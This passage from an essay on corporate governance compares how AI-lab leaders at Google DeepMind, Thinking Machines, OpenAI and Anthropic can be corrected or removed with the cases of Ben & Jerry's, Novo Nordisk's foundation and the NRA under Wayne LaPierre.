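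Texas law adds another obstacle by letting a company refuse derivative suits, which stockholders bring on the company's behalf, from anyone who owns less than 3% of the stock. SpaceX has done so. To bring such a suit, a stockholder would need $30 billion of shares for every $1 trillion that SpaceX is worth.

*Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) argues that even investors who trust Musk's judgment, and may be glad that nobody can interfere with it, should worry about how he divides the gains between himself and them. For example, Musk controlled both companies when SpaceX bought xAI, and too high a price would have benefited xAI's owners at the expense of SpaceX's other stockholders. The question could come up again, since SpaceX's IPO filing prompted speculation that the company would buy Tesla, according to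 Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk's interplanetary manifesto*.

### Google: a lab head two levels below the founders

Larry Page and Sergey Brin stopped running Alphabet in 2019, but they can still choose its directors. Their Class B shares carry ten votes each, while the company's Class C shares have none. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, the text of an earlier stockholder proposal, puts their holdings at 52% of the votes and less than 11% of the stock. At the annual meeting in June 2026, they held 52.7% of the votes. Neither has a majority alone, so if they disagreed, the other stockholders could decide the result.

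Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, therefore keeps the job only as long as the founders are content. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and is responsible for its Gemini models, reports to Pichai. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) lists ten board nominees, including Page, Brin and Pichai but not Hassabis.

Hassabis has less legal protection against dismissal than Altman. Dismissing Altman appears to require the votes of six of OpenAI's eight outside directors. Pichai could presumably replace Hassabis without any board vote, though he would be foolish to do so without asking Page and Brin first.

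Google might lose a lot by replacing Hassabis. He co-founded DeepMind, has led it since 2010 and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Some researchers would probably follow him to another company. They would be less likely to force Google to take him back than OpenAI's staff were to force Sam Altman's return in 2023. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising and would survive without them, whereas OpenAI would have had little left to sell if its researchers had gone. Google's employees also hold listed Alphabet shares, whose value depends much less on one person than the value of OpenAI's equity did.

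### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

DeepMind's founders saw this weakness early and tried for about six years to correct it. Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman sold the company to Google in 2014, reportedly for about £400 million. They got Google to promise that an ethics board would oversee the use of their technology, but Google never published the board's membership.

DeepMind had a chance to ask for more independence in 2015, when Google reorganised itself under Alphabet and gave some of its businesses more autonomy. The Wall Street Journal described the negotiations that followed in a May 2021 report. At a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017, DeepMind's leaders said they planned to separate from Google and become a "global interest company". The phrase has no legal meaning, so they later settled on an existing British form, the company limited by guarantee, which has no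 shareholders and is used by many charities.

Under the proposal, Alphabet would have continued to pay for DeepMind's research and received an exclusive licence to the results. In return, it would have accepted limits on how it used them, including a ban on weapons and surveillance. DeepMind registered new companies in 2019 to prepare for the change.

Google ended the talks in 2021, and Hassabis told the staff that April. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives was to oversee DeepMind's work.

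As head of a company limited by guarantee, Hassabis would have been in much the same position as Cole, the hypothetical nonprofit leader, except that his board would have depended on Alphabet's money. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, so a threat to leave without that money would not have been very credible.

The main difficulty for DeepMind's founders was that they had already sold their shares when they asked for a safeguard comparable to Anthropic's trust. Alphabet owned DeepMind outright, so they needed its consent, and it had little reason to give up control of a laboratory it had paid for. They could offer only their continued goodwill, whereas Anthropic set up its trust while its founders still had something to bargain with.

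Hassabis kept his influence after trying to separate DeepMind from Google. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, and put him in charge of both. He now runs a much larger laboratory, but Google can remove him.

### How a parent company moves a lab head

Suleyman's career shows how little formality a parent company needs to move a lab leader out of his job. He led DeepMind's applied work until 2019, when he went on leave after complaints about how he managed staff, for which he later apologised. By the end of that year he had moved to a policy job at Google. Although he had co-founded DeepMind, he had no shares he could use to contest the decision and no separate stockholders to appeal to.

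Suleyman left in 2022 and co-founded a start-up, Inflection AI. In March 2024 Microsoft hired him and most of Inflection's staff, and made him chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI. Two years later Microsoft put another executive in charge of its Copilot assistant and left him to concentrate on developing models.

Microsoft was able to narrow Suleyman's role without dismissing him. Although his title includes the words "chief executive", he is a senior manager whose boss can change his responsibilities. A parent company can give part of a lab head's job to someone else while leaving the title and salary unchanged. The board of an independent company such as OpenAI could also narrow its chief executive's role, but that person runs the whole company and supplies most of the board's information.

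This makes a lab inside a large company the easiest kind to correct, if the people above it want to. It also means that nobody inside the lab can resist for long if the parent company wants to release a model sooner.

### Thinking Machines: control through the boardroom

In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up run by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, was close to raising $2 billion. The terms gave Murati a board vote equal to all the other directors' votes plus one (Palazzolo and Mascarenhas, *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal*).

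If there are *n* other directors, Murati has *n* + 1 votes out of 2*n* + 1, which is always a majority. On a board of five, she would have five votes and the other directors four in total. Her opponents couldn't outvote her by adding directors, because she would gain one vote for each new director. Palazzolo's *VCs Are Giving AI Founders Ever More Leverage* describes the result as a veto over decisions such as accepting a takeover offer or firing executives. Delaware law allows a charter to give one director extra votes.

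Fortune's *The new extreme in founder-friendly deals* (2025) described Murati's control over her board as tighter than Zuckerberg's over Meta's. Murati can outvote her directors, while Zuckerberg has one of twelve votes on his board and would have to replace directors who defied him.

A director with a weighted board vote loses it if she loses her seat, and stockholders can normally remove directors. Murati's investors could in theory remove her this way, but the founders' shares appear to prevent it. Those shares reportedly carry 100 votes each, and the other founders have reportedly agreed to let Murati vote theirs.

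Murati's votes protected her job at Thinking Machines, but they could not make people stay. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) describes how several key employees, including co-founders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went back to OpenAI within about a week in January 2026. Murati had seen at OpenAI how a threatened walkout could defeat a board that had the legal power to act.

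### The case for leaving founders in control

Founders with most of the votes can make investments that take many years to pay off, and Meta's directors defend its two classes of stock on these grounds. In 2025, for example, Meta reported spending about $21 billion, or 18% of its total costs, on Reality Labs, its virtual reality and smart glasses division. Activist investors would probably have forced a chief executive with no votes to cut that budget years ago.

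They might have been right to do so. Spending $21 billion a year on a distant goal shows that Zuckerberg can think long-term, but he may have chosen the wrong goal. The same doubt applies to his AI spending. Meta's shares lost $214 billion in value when that spending alarmed investors in October 2025, according to NorthStar's proposal. Zuckerberg didn't have to change course to keep his job.

Founder control also protects a company from a takeover. In 2006 Yahoo offered about $1 billion for Facebook, as Meta was then called, and Zuckerberg refused. Twenty years later the company was worth about $1.5 trillion. This is the best-known success for founder control, partly because it turned out so well. Founders who refused a good offer and then failed are less famous.

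Under Meta's charter, the Class B stockholders could still veto a sale of the company after Zuckerberg lost his majority. They keep that veto until their class falls below 35% of the votes, which, at ten votes per share, is about 5% of all the shares. For an AI lab, such a veto could keep a powerful model away from a reckless buyer, if the founder is more careful than the buyer.

Investors seem increasingly willing to accept these terms. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The strong returns Jay Ritter has found for such companies may help explain why, though investors who want shares in a popular company often have no choice.

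### The case against, and what can still correct a founder

The main objection to founder voting control is that nobody can correct a founder who is wrong. *Give Each Share an Equal Vote* (2024), by the Investor Alliance for Human Rights, quotes Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who gave internal documents to the press. She told the Senate in 2021 that nobody was holding Zuckerberg accountable "but himself".

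NorthStar (2026) blames Meta's voting structure for a series of failures, including two court verdicts against the company in one week of March 2026. Its proposal also cites more than $2 billion in regulatory fines in 2022. The fines are limited evidence, because large companies without a controlling founder also pay heavy fines and NorthStar doesn't show that a different board would have avoided these. But such a board could at least have considered replacing the chief executive.

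Meta's stockholders have had some recourse in court. They accused its directors of failing to supervise how Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, the former chief operating officer, handled users' data. The directors settled for $190 million in November 2025, without a judgment against them. Because it was a derivative suit, small stockholders could pursue it without winning a vote. At SpaceX, the 3% rule would have stopped them unless they owned shares worth many billions of dollars.

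Regulators can limit a founder's control as well as impose fines. The Federal Trade Commission's order led Meta to add the protection for privacy directors to its charter, where it is the only limit on Zuckerberg's power to remove a director. Outside stockholders have never won anything comparable by voting.

The argument for founder control also weakens the longer that control lasts. Morck and colleagues found that founding families added value at young companies but were associated with lower value at old ones. NorthStar's suggested seven-year phase-out would fit that finding, since it would give a founder time to prove a long-term bet before stockholders judge it. Meta's charter sets no such date and lets Zuckerberg pass Class B shares to his children, who would keep the ten votes per share even if they had never worked at the company.

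## Ben & Jerry's and Novo Nordisk: companies with a mission body above or beside the owner

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, people whom investors did not choose elect most or all of the directors. Two companies outside AI tried versions of this much earlier, each with a hired chief executive. At Ben & Jerry's, the American ice-cream maker, a board responsible for the social mission operated alongside an owner that chose the chief executive. At Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company that makes Ozempic, a foundation holds most of the votes. Both companies replaced their chief executive in 2025, and both replacements lasted.

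### What Unilever agreed to in 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978. They kept control through a second class of stock after the company went public in 1984. By 1999 the share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, which attracted buyers, and the consumer goods company Unilever bought the company in 2000. Unilever accepted unusual terms to get the deal. Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) describe them in detail in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*.

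Vermont law lets the stockholders of a closely held company limit the board's powers by agreement, or do without a board altogether. Unilever kept every power that the agreement did not expressly give to the board:

| Matter | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Appointing the chief executive | Unilever, after "good faith consultation" with one or two directors |
| Finance and operations | Unilever and the chief executive |
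| The social mission | Mainly the board, working with the chief executive |
| Use of the brand | The chief executive, but the board can block uses that it reasonably thinks would damage the brand's integrity |
| Charitable giving | The board |

The board had eleven seats. Unilever filled two, one of them with the chief executive. The other nine belonged to independent "Class I" directors, who elected one another and the chair. Unilever could remove a Class I director only if a majority of the Class I directors asked it to in writing, under section 6.14 of the merger agreement, as quoted in Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026).

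On paper, these directors were as safe from outsiders as the board of Cole, the invented nonprofit leader. Unlike Cole's board, however, they could not dismiss the chief executive. Unilever had to consult one or two of them before appointing a chief executive, but it could ignore their advice. The clause covers only appointments, although an owner who dismisses one chief executive soon has to appoint another.

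### The quarrel over Israel

For about twenty years the two sides kept their disagreements private. The board sometimes got its way on business questions too. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. According to the board, it objected that the closure would conflict with the social mission, and Unilever kept the plant open.

The open conflict began in July 2021, when Anuradha Mittal chaired the board. Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank and would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who had made and sold its ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. Zinger could not stop deliveries to the West Bank, because Israeli law bars companies from refusing customers based on where they live.

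The independent directors did not want the announcement to mention continued sales in Israel. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, had a sentence added saying the company would stay there "through a different arrangement". The directors protested to NBC that the statement did not reflect their position. Although they had primary responsibility for the mission, the people who ran the company's website worked for the chief executive.

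At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to run the business in Israel and the West Bank. The independent directors then sued Unilever, which settled that December by agreeing to pay $5 million over two years for human rights groups and to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. The directors sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had blocked some of the payments and censored the company's statements about Gaza.

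### The removal of David Stever

David Stever joined Ben & Jerry's in 1988 and became its chief executive in 2023. In March 2025 the company told the court that Unilever was replacing him because he supported Ben & Jerry's activism, and that Unilever had not consulted the board as the merger agreement required. Unilever denied censoring the company and said Stever had resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

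The two accounts can't both be right, but under either one Unilever had the power to choose the chief executive. In Ben & Jerry's account, Unilever broke a promise about how to use that power. A court that agreed might order Unilever to consult the directors properly, after which it could appoint the same successor.

Stever did not return, and Greenfield left the company that September. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, links Greenfield's departure to the dismissal. Jochanan Senf replaced Stever as chief executive and was still running the company in December 2026, while Cohen campaigned against its owner (Brady, 2026, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*).

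Stever's supporters included a board willing to sue and, apparently, both of the company's founders, but they lacked two advantages that Sam Altman's had. OpenAI's staff could take their knowledge to Microsoft and continue the same work, whereas Ben & Jerry's employees could not have taken the brand, the factories or the supermarket freezer space. Altman's supporters also only had to persuade a few directors who did not answer to an owner, while Stever's would have had to persuade a sole owner with no reason to reconsider.

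### How Magnum emptied the board

In December 2025 Unilever moved its ice-cream brands, including Ben & Jerry's, into a separate listed company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Unilever kept 19.9% of the shares, according to Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* (2026). Fried and Reiter suspect that Unilever acted partly to protect itself from the independent directors.

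Under the merger agreement, Magnum could not remove the independent directors unless they asked it to. Instead, it changed the rules on who could serve. A new nine-year limit, which counted years already served, disqualified Mittal and two others. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. Altogether, six of the eight sitting directors left (Bloomberg Law, *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud*, 2026). Only Senf and another appointee of the parent company remained (ConfectioneryNews, *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle*, 2026).

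The former directors added these changes to their lawsuit. On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the board's powers were "limited and outlined exhaustively" and did not include suing on behalf of Ben & Jerry's (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). The board therefore cannot sue in the company's name over how the owner appoints or removes directors. The former directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules, and claims over missed payments continue.

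The ruling shows that the 2000 agreement protected the independent directors from removal but did not clearly give them a way to enforce that protection on the company's behalf. The agreement also seems to have left the owner enough control over the bylaws to redefine who could be a director, though a court may yet find that Magnum went too far.

Within days, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the charitable foundation it had funded for decades. Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly, but a spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) reports that the new directors have experience in civil rights, free speech and environmental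 justice. They may well hold much the same views as their predecessors, but they also know what happened to those predecessors.

Mittal is suing Unilever for defamation, alleging a campaign to "vilify, denigrate and intimidate" her into leaving (Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026)). Magnum has accused her of being abusive and fostering a toxic culture (Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026)). No court has ruled on either allegation.

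### The case against guardians who answer to nobody

Fried and Reiter use this history to criticise OpenAI and Anthropic. They study what they call "self-appointed mission guardians", people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. They have found only three companies that combined such guardians with profit-seeking investors whose interests could clash sharply with the mission: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

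Fried and Reiter start from the difficulty of measuring a mission. A company can tie a manager's pay to profit, but nobody can write a bonus formula for benefiting humanity. Investors can't vote out the mission's guardians, and neither can the public those guardians are supposed to serve. They call the guardians "agents without principals".

Most critics of such arrangements expect guardians to do too little, gradually giving way because the company needs money and its employees own stock. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen, but add that guardians may also do too much. Because nobody can correct them, guardians may take a step that both hurts investors and sets back the mission as the guardians themselves understand it, a combination Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

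The Ben & Jerry's directors' decision brought Unilever lawsuits, political criticism and sales of its stock, and Zinger ended up with permanent rights in place of a licence that was about to expire. OpenAI's board put the company at risk by dismissing Altman, but he ended up in charge and most of his opponents lost their seats. Some safety-minded researchers later left. Fried and Reiter allow that the directors in either case may have had other motives, but they think motive made no difference to the result. They doubt that directors who answered to people with money at stake would have let either crisis happen.

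### Why the paper prefers Anthropic

When Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, Anthropic had not yet created its founders' share. They thought a similar crisis much less likely there than at OpenAI, for several reasons:

1. OpenAI's Foundation must pursue only its mission, while Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may also weigh investors' interests.
2. The Foundation appoints every director of the company and can veto some decisions. The trust appoints four of seven directors and has no comparable vetoes.
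3. Some decisions of Anthropic's board could require either the consent of a director whom investors had chosen or the votes of 61% of the directors. The trust's four made up only 57%.
4. A large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

Fried and Reiter call the last of these a "kill switch" (Anthropic's lawyers had called it a failsafe) and expect it to work mainly as a threat. The trust's directors know that investors could remove them, so they avoid doing anything that nearly all investors would oppose. If an AI model were truly dangerous, investors might hesitate to use the switch, because they too would be at risk and would fear public criticism or government intervention. They would be more likely to use it against directors whom most people thought unreasonable.

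Fried and Reiter admit that the switch also makes the guardians less able to protect the public. They don't claim to know whether having it at OpenAI would make society better off. They doubt that guardians at one or two companies achieve much, because rivals without guardians can pursue whatever projects those companies abandon.

OpenAI's investors can remove up to a third of the company's directors in a year, which is a weak substitute for the switch. Fried and Reiter read the charter as requiring two-thirds of the votes not held by the Foundation for a removal. That is easier to reach than two-thirds of all votes, but Microsoft could still block a removal alone, because its 27% of the company made up more than a third of the non-Foundation votes when the restructuring closed.

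Fried and Reiter also argue that the duties of a public benefit corporation's directors barely protect investors. They wrote that Delaware's courts had given no guidance on balancing profit with a public benefit. The MPower ruling has since strengthened their case. It was the first to address how that balancing relates to the duty to seek the best price, according to Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Exempts PBC Directors from Revlon Duties* (2026).

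They don't expect OpenAI's present directors to repeat the events of 2023, because the directors are different people, rivals have caught up, and engineers could take any abandoned project elsewhere. They worry instead about future directors, who are still unknown. The Ben & Jerry's directors of 2000 had served quietly on its public board, and Unilever could hardly have predicted what their successors would do two decades later.

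### How much one ice-cream company can prove

Three companies are a very small sample. By the paper's account, one went about twenty years without an open conflict and then failed, one nearly collapsed, and one has had no such crisis. The paper also discloses that Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes. He was therefore not a complete outsider to the subject, though this does not make his argument wrong.

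The harm to Unilever's investors is also hard to measure. Fried and Reiter estimate that its market value fell by almost $10 billion around the announcement, and Gioino puts the fall at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. But Unilever reported disappointing results in the same week, and in January 2022 investors reacted badly to its failed £50 billion bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business. Alan Jope, Unilever's chief executive, announced his retirement that September. The paper counts his departure among the events of the battle, although the headline of the news story it cites mentions the "GSK debacle" and the arrival of an activist investor. The ice-cream dispute surely cost Unilever something, but probably much less than these totals.

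The claim that the directors defeated their own mission has a different weakness. They failed because Unilever controlled the chief executive and could transfer the rights to Zinger over their objections, so someone who favours strong guardians could conclude that the directors needed more power. Fried and Reiter concede in a footnote that the directors may have misjudged the limits of their authority, or may have cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

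OpenAI's old board is a better test, because it had full legal control and could dismiss the chief executive, yet its attempt to remove Altman failed. The pressure to reverse the decision came from employees and Microsoft, so even the strongest legal powers would not have saved it. It is hard to know whether the attempt made OpenAI less safe, because Altman would also have stayed if the board had never acted, and some of the researchers might have left anyway. The paper says only that OpenAI "may well" have become less safe.

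Guardians may also do good that outsiders don't see. If a chief executive drops a reckless plan because the guardians would object, it is unlikely to appear in a lawsuit or newspaper story. The Waterbury plant is a rare case that became public, and only because the directors described it in a later complaint. Counting crises therefore tends to make guardians look worse than they are.

The former directors and Cohen believe the arrangement worked until the brand's owners, first Unilever and then Magnum, stopped honouring it. In June 2026 Cohen accused Magnum of being in the "process of destroying" the brand's future by silencing its criticism of President Trump (The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum* (2026)). Magnum says the brand is still a "bold voice for social justice". Unilever says it followed the merger agreement all along (BakeryAndSnacks'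 *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026)).

The events of 2026 give both sides some support. Fried told Gioino that the directors could do whatever they wanted and that Unilever couldn't easily remove them. Yet Magnum removed them all within weeks of the spin-off by rewriting the eligibility rules. The paper responds that the move may prove unlawful, and that for more than four years everyone behaved as if the directors could not be removed. That is fair, but it means the directors' independence depended partly on Unilever's reluctance to test it. An owner that had acted sooner might have avoided most of the damage, and a mission body that relied on the same protection would have been weaker than its members thought.

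On dismissing a chief executive, the case supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's. A mission body that can't choose the chief executive depends on the owner's employee to carry out its decisions, and that employee has good reason to side with the owner when the two disagree. Stever apparently did not side with the owner, and he lost his job.

### Who holds the kill switch now

Anthropic's new share classes undermine the paper's comparison. Fried and Reiter noted that the seven co-founders, who by their estimate owned slightly less than 2% each, could make the switch harder for other investors to use. They expected a stock market listing to reduce this problem by diluting the founders. The November 2026 listing did dilute the founders' financial stake, but the Class F share preserves their majority of the general vote.

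If that share counts in a vote on the trust, outside investors can't use the switch without the founders' support. The founders may need only the employees' support to use it, if Mowshowitz is right. But if the unpublished trust agreement counts only other stockholders' votes, investors may still be able to use the switch without the founders.

On the more likely reading, the switch has passed from investors to the founders, who are colleagues of the chief executive whom the trust is supposed to oversee. They could still use it to stop trustees who behaved recklessly, but they might also use it to protect Dario Amodei from a dismissal that most investors supported, which is not the purpose Fried and Reiter had in mind.

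The change also removes some of the reassurance the paper offers investors. Investors used to face one group they could not easily replace, and now they face two, because the founders' company can also outvote them. Unlike the trustees, the founders at least own billions of dollars of Anthropic stock, so a collapse would hurt them too.

Even so, people whom nobody can replace may act rashly as well as timidly. That general warning applies to the seven founders about as well as to the trustees. Fried himself told Gioino that Anthropic's arrangement was untested and that others might copy it if it worked for 10 or 15 years, but Anthropic changed it within six months.

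### Novo Nordisk's foundation

Fried and Reiter don't count Novo Nordisk among the companies with dangerous guardians, although a self-governing foundation controls it. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has to provide a stable basis for the company's business and research, and to support medical research, diabetes care in Danish hospitals, and other scientific and humanitarian causes. It pays for most of this with money the company earns. A foundation that let the company decline would have less to give away, so its interests are close to those of other stockholders. (The trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey, and uses its dividends to run a school, is in a similar position.)

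The Foundation owns about 28% of Novo Nordisk's stock through a company called Novo Holdings, but it has about 77% of the votes because each of its Class A shares carries ten times as many votes as a publicly traded Class B share. The Foundation's own rules forbid it to sell the Class A shares. Novo Nordisk's employees elect some of the directors, as Danish law entitles them to, and the Foundation's votes decide who fills the other seats.

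The Foundation has the same voting power as Alder, the invented founder who can replace the whole board. But Alder is also the chief executive, whereas Novo Nordisk's chief executive is an employee with no board seat. He can't vote on his own dismissal, and he doesn't control enough shares to reverse it.

### Two removals in six months

Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen became Novo Nordisk's chief executive in 2017 and led the company as its diabetes and weight-loss drugs became highly successful. Then its American rival Eli Lilly gained ground, and Novo Nordisk's share price fell by more than half in under a year. On 16 May 2025 the company announced that Jørgensen would step down, by agreement with the board. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the Foundation and had been chief executive before Jørgensen, joined the board's meetings as an observer. Mike Doustdar, who ran the company's international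 business, took over as chief executive in August.

The Foundation then sought a larger and faster change to the board than the directors, who wanted to add a few people with new skills and keep most existing members. In October the company announced that the two sides could not agree and that the chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors would leave. Shareholders elected replacements at a special meeting on 14 November, and Sørensen became chair.

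The independent directors could have stayed and forced a contested vote, but they would have lost. Even with the support of every stockholder except the Foundation, they would have had about 23% of the votes. For the same reason, employees or investors who wanted Jørgensen back could not have won a friendlier board without the Foundation's consent.

OpenAI's board had just as clear a right to dismiss its chief executive in 2023, but the directors had to defend the decision alone. At Novo Nordisk three things worked together:

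- The Foundation had enough votes to defeat any attempt to reverse the dismissal.
- A separate company board could plan the change, choose a successor who knew the business and explain the decision to investors.
- The Foundation was paying close attention, through a chair who had run the company for sixteen years.

Votes alone would probably have been enough to keep Jørgensen from returning. The other two factors made the change orderly, which matters more at a company whose staff could easily find work elsewhere. An uninterested owner may leave a failing chief executive in place for years, however many votes it has.

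This was still an easy case. The share price had collapsed, Jørgensen left without a public fight, and Novo Nordisk would have kept its factories and patents even if some managers had followed him out. It doesn't show that a foundation could remove a chief executive who, like Altman, was popular with staff and making investors rich.

Novo Nordisk's Foundation could overrule the company's board in October 2025 because the two boards had mostly different members. A similar intervention is less likely at OpenAI, where the two boards share many members.

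### Foundation-owned companies in general

Denmark has many foundation-owned companies besides Novo Nordisk, including the brewer Carlsberg, so researchers there can study more than one or two examples. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Steen Thomsen and colleagues, found that foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies.

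Novo Nordisk fits the pattern, with only three chief executives between 1981 and 2025, who served almost fifteen years each on average. Jørgensen's tenure was the shortest, at eight years.

Low turnover could mean that foundations are patient owners who don't panic after a bad year, or that they are too comfortable with the managers they know. The longer survival of their companies favours the first explanation, though careful borrowing alone might explain that survival. A foundation with most of the votes can make a dismissal last, but such owners dismiss people less often on average, which is a reason not to treat 2025 as typical.

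In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Henry Hansmann and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies tended to perform better when there was more distance between the foundation and the company's management, for instance because different people sat on the two boards. With some distance, a foundation's directors can judge the company much as an outside owner would. This is a correlation, and well-run foundations may be more likely to keep the boards separate.

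By that standard, Novo Nordisk weakened outside oversight of its chief executive when it replaced its board. Sørensen became chair of the company's board while still chairing the Foundation, so he was responsible for the new chief executive's results and also had to judge them on the Foundation's behalf.

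## The National Rifle Association: a nonprofit leader without shares who stayed for three decades

The National Rifle Association (NRA), the American gun-rights group, has no owner, whereas Novo Nordisk has a foundation with enough votes to make a dismissal last. The NRA is a New York nonprofit with about 5.5 million members by its own count. Wayne LaPierre ran it as executive vice president from 1991 until January 2024. He had no stock and no vote on the board, and the directors had to re-elect him every year.

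LaPierre's tenure shows that a leader without an ownership stake can still be hard to remove. He stayed for a quarter of a century after directors began to question his conduct in the late 1990s, and resigned only when a court was about to hear the case for removing him.

### A board of 76 directors

Much of what outsiders know about LaPierre's methods comes from the New York Attorney General's *Amended and Supplemental Verified Complaint* (2021). The complaint presents one side's case, but it draws on sworn testimony, including LaPierre's own, and a jury later found that he had breached his duties.

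The NRA's members elect 76 directors, 75 of them for three-year terms. Under the 2019 bylaws, a nine-person nominating committee elected by the board prepared the ballot. Members could add a candidate by petition with signatures equal to 0.5% of the ballots cast at the last election. If 150,000 people had voted, that meant 750 signatures.

This made LaPierre formally more accountable than Cole, the invented nonprofit leader, whose directors elect each other. But a critic who won a seat had only one of 76 votes. If a third of the three-year terms ended each year, LaPierre's opponents would have had to win about three-quarters of the seats at two elections in a row to reach a majority of 39.

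A board that size can't supervise anyone closely, so committees did much of the work. An executive committee of 23 could use most of the board's powers. The NRA's president, an unpaid officer elected by the board, appointed most committee members, including the five on the audit committee. The president and two vice presidents also set LaPierre's pay.

A chief executive who could influence the choice of president therefore had little to fear from most other directors. The nominating committee formally proposed the officers, but according to the complaint, who got the posts depended largely on LaPierre's support.

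### Elections, contracts and information

The complaint alleges that after directors questioned him in the late 1990s, LaPierre used NRA money to influence board elections. He had the association hire staff to organise volunteers, who campaigned for his preferred candidates at its annual meetings.

Some directors also had money at stake. The NRA paid several of them as consultants, though they received no salary for serving on the board. One, a former professional football player, received $150,000 a year for most of his time as a director. His contract required monthly reports on his fundraising, but the NRA gave investigators no record of what he had done. Other directors went on big-game hunts at a contractor's expense, on LaPierre's instructions. These directors might have lost their contracts or trips if LaPierre had been replaced, whereas a director who owns stock gains if a better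 chief executive takes over.

LaPierre was also generous to people who left. After the NRA dismissed its head of general operations in 2016, it paid him about $1.8 million for "consulting services". LaPierre knew of no services the former executive had provided, but thought the money was well spent because it kept the man's goodwill. The contract also barred the former executive from criticising the NRA.

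The attorney general alleged that LaPierre had a secret contract that guaranteed him an income from the NRA for life, even if the board removed him. Such a contract would have made it expensive to dismiss him, but the board could still have done so.

He also controlled what the directors knew. The NRA's largest contractor was Ackerman McQueen, an advertising agency that charged it about $32 million in 2018. LaPierre and other executives ran up travel and restaurant bills through Ackerman, which passed them on to the NRA as a lump sum for "out of pocket expenses". Neither the audit committee nor the outside auditors knew about the arrangement. Finance employees took a list of complaints to the audit committee in 2018, but according to the attorney general, nobody properly investigated them.

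### Oliver North's challenge

The most serious internal challenge came from Oliver North, a retired Marine officer and Fox News presenter whom LaPierre himself had recruited. In spring 2018 LaPierre asked him to become NRA president. North wanted to replace his television income, so LaPierre arranged a job for him at Ackerman that paid $6.9 million over three years, and the NRA guaranteed the pay.

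North took office that September and began looking into the association's finances. He was especially worried about Brewer, a law firm that charged the NRA about $19 million in its first year. In March 2019 he asked the audit committee for an independent review of the firm's bills. LaPierre wrote to North at least twice demanding that he stop. LaPierre regarded the presidency as "largely ceremonial" and said North had a conflict of interest, because Brewer's work included matters involving Ackerman, North's employer.

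LaPierre had a point about the conflict. Someone who earns over $2 million a year from a contractor is badly placed to question the lawyers examining it. But LaPierre had arranged that job for North, and the independent review North wanted would have avoided the conflict. The NRA did hire a second law firm, but only to check whether management had the authority to hire Brewer, and nobody examined whether the fees were reasonable.

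On 24 April 2019 LaPierre's assistant told North that LaPierre would not support him for another term as president. The next day North told the executive committee that he planned to form a crisis committee to supervise a review, but he lost the presidency that spring. LaPierre later testified that North had been "working to stack" the audit committee to get rid of Brewer. PBS reports that North had accused LaPierre of behaving like a dictator.

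North could appoint committees and was formally responsible for overseeing LaPierre, but he needed LaPierre's support to keep the post that gave him those powers. He also spent weeks sending letters, which gave LaPierre time to respond. OpenAI's directors avoided that mistake in 2023 by keeping their plans from Sam Altman until they had voted.

### The lawsuit and the attempted bankruptcy

In August 2020 Letitia James, New York's attorney general, sued the NRA, LaPierre and three other current or former executives. She asked the court to dissolve the association, remove LaPierre and make the executives repay what they had misspent.

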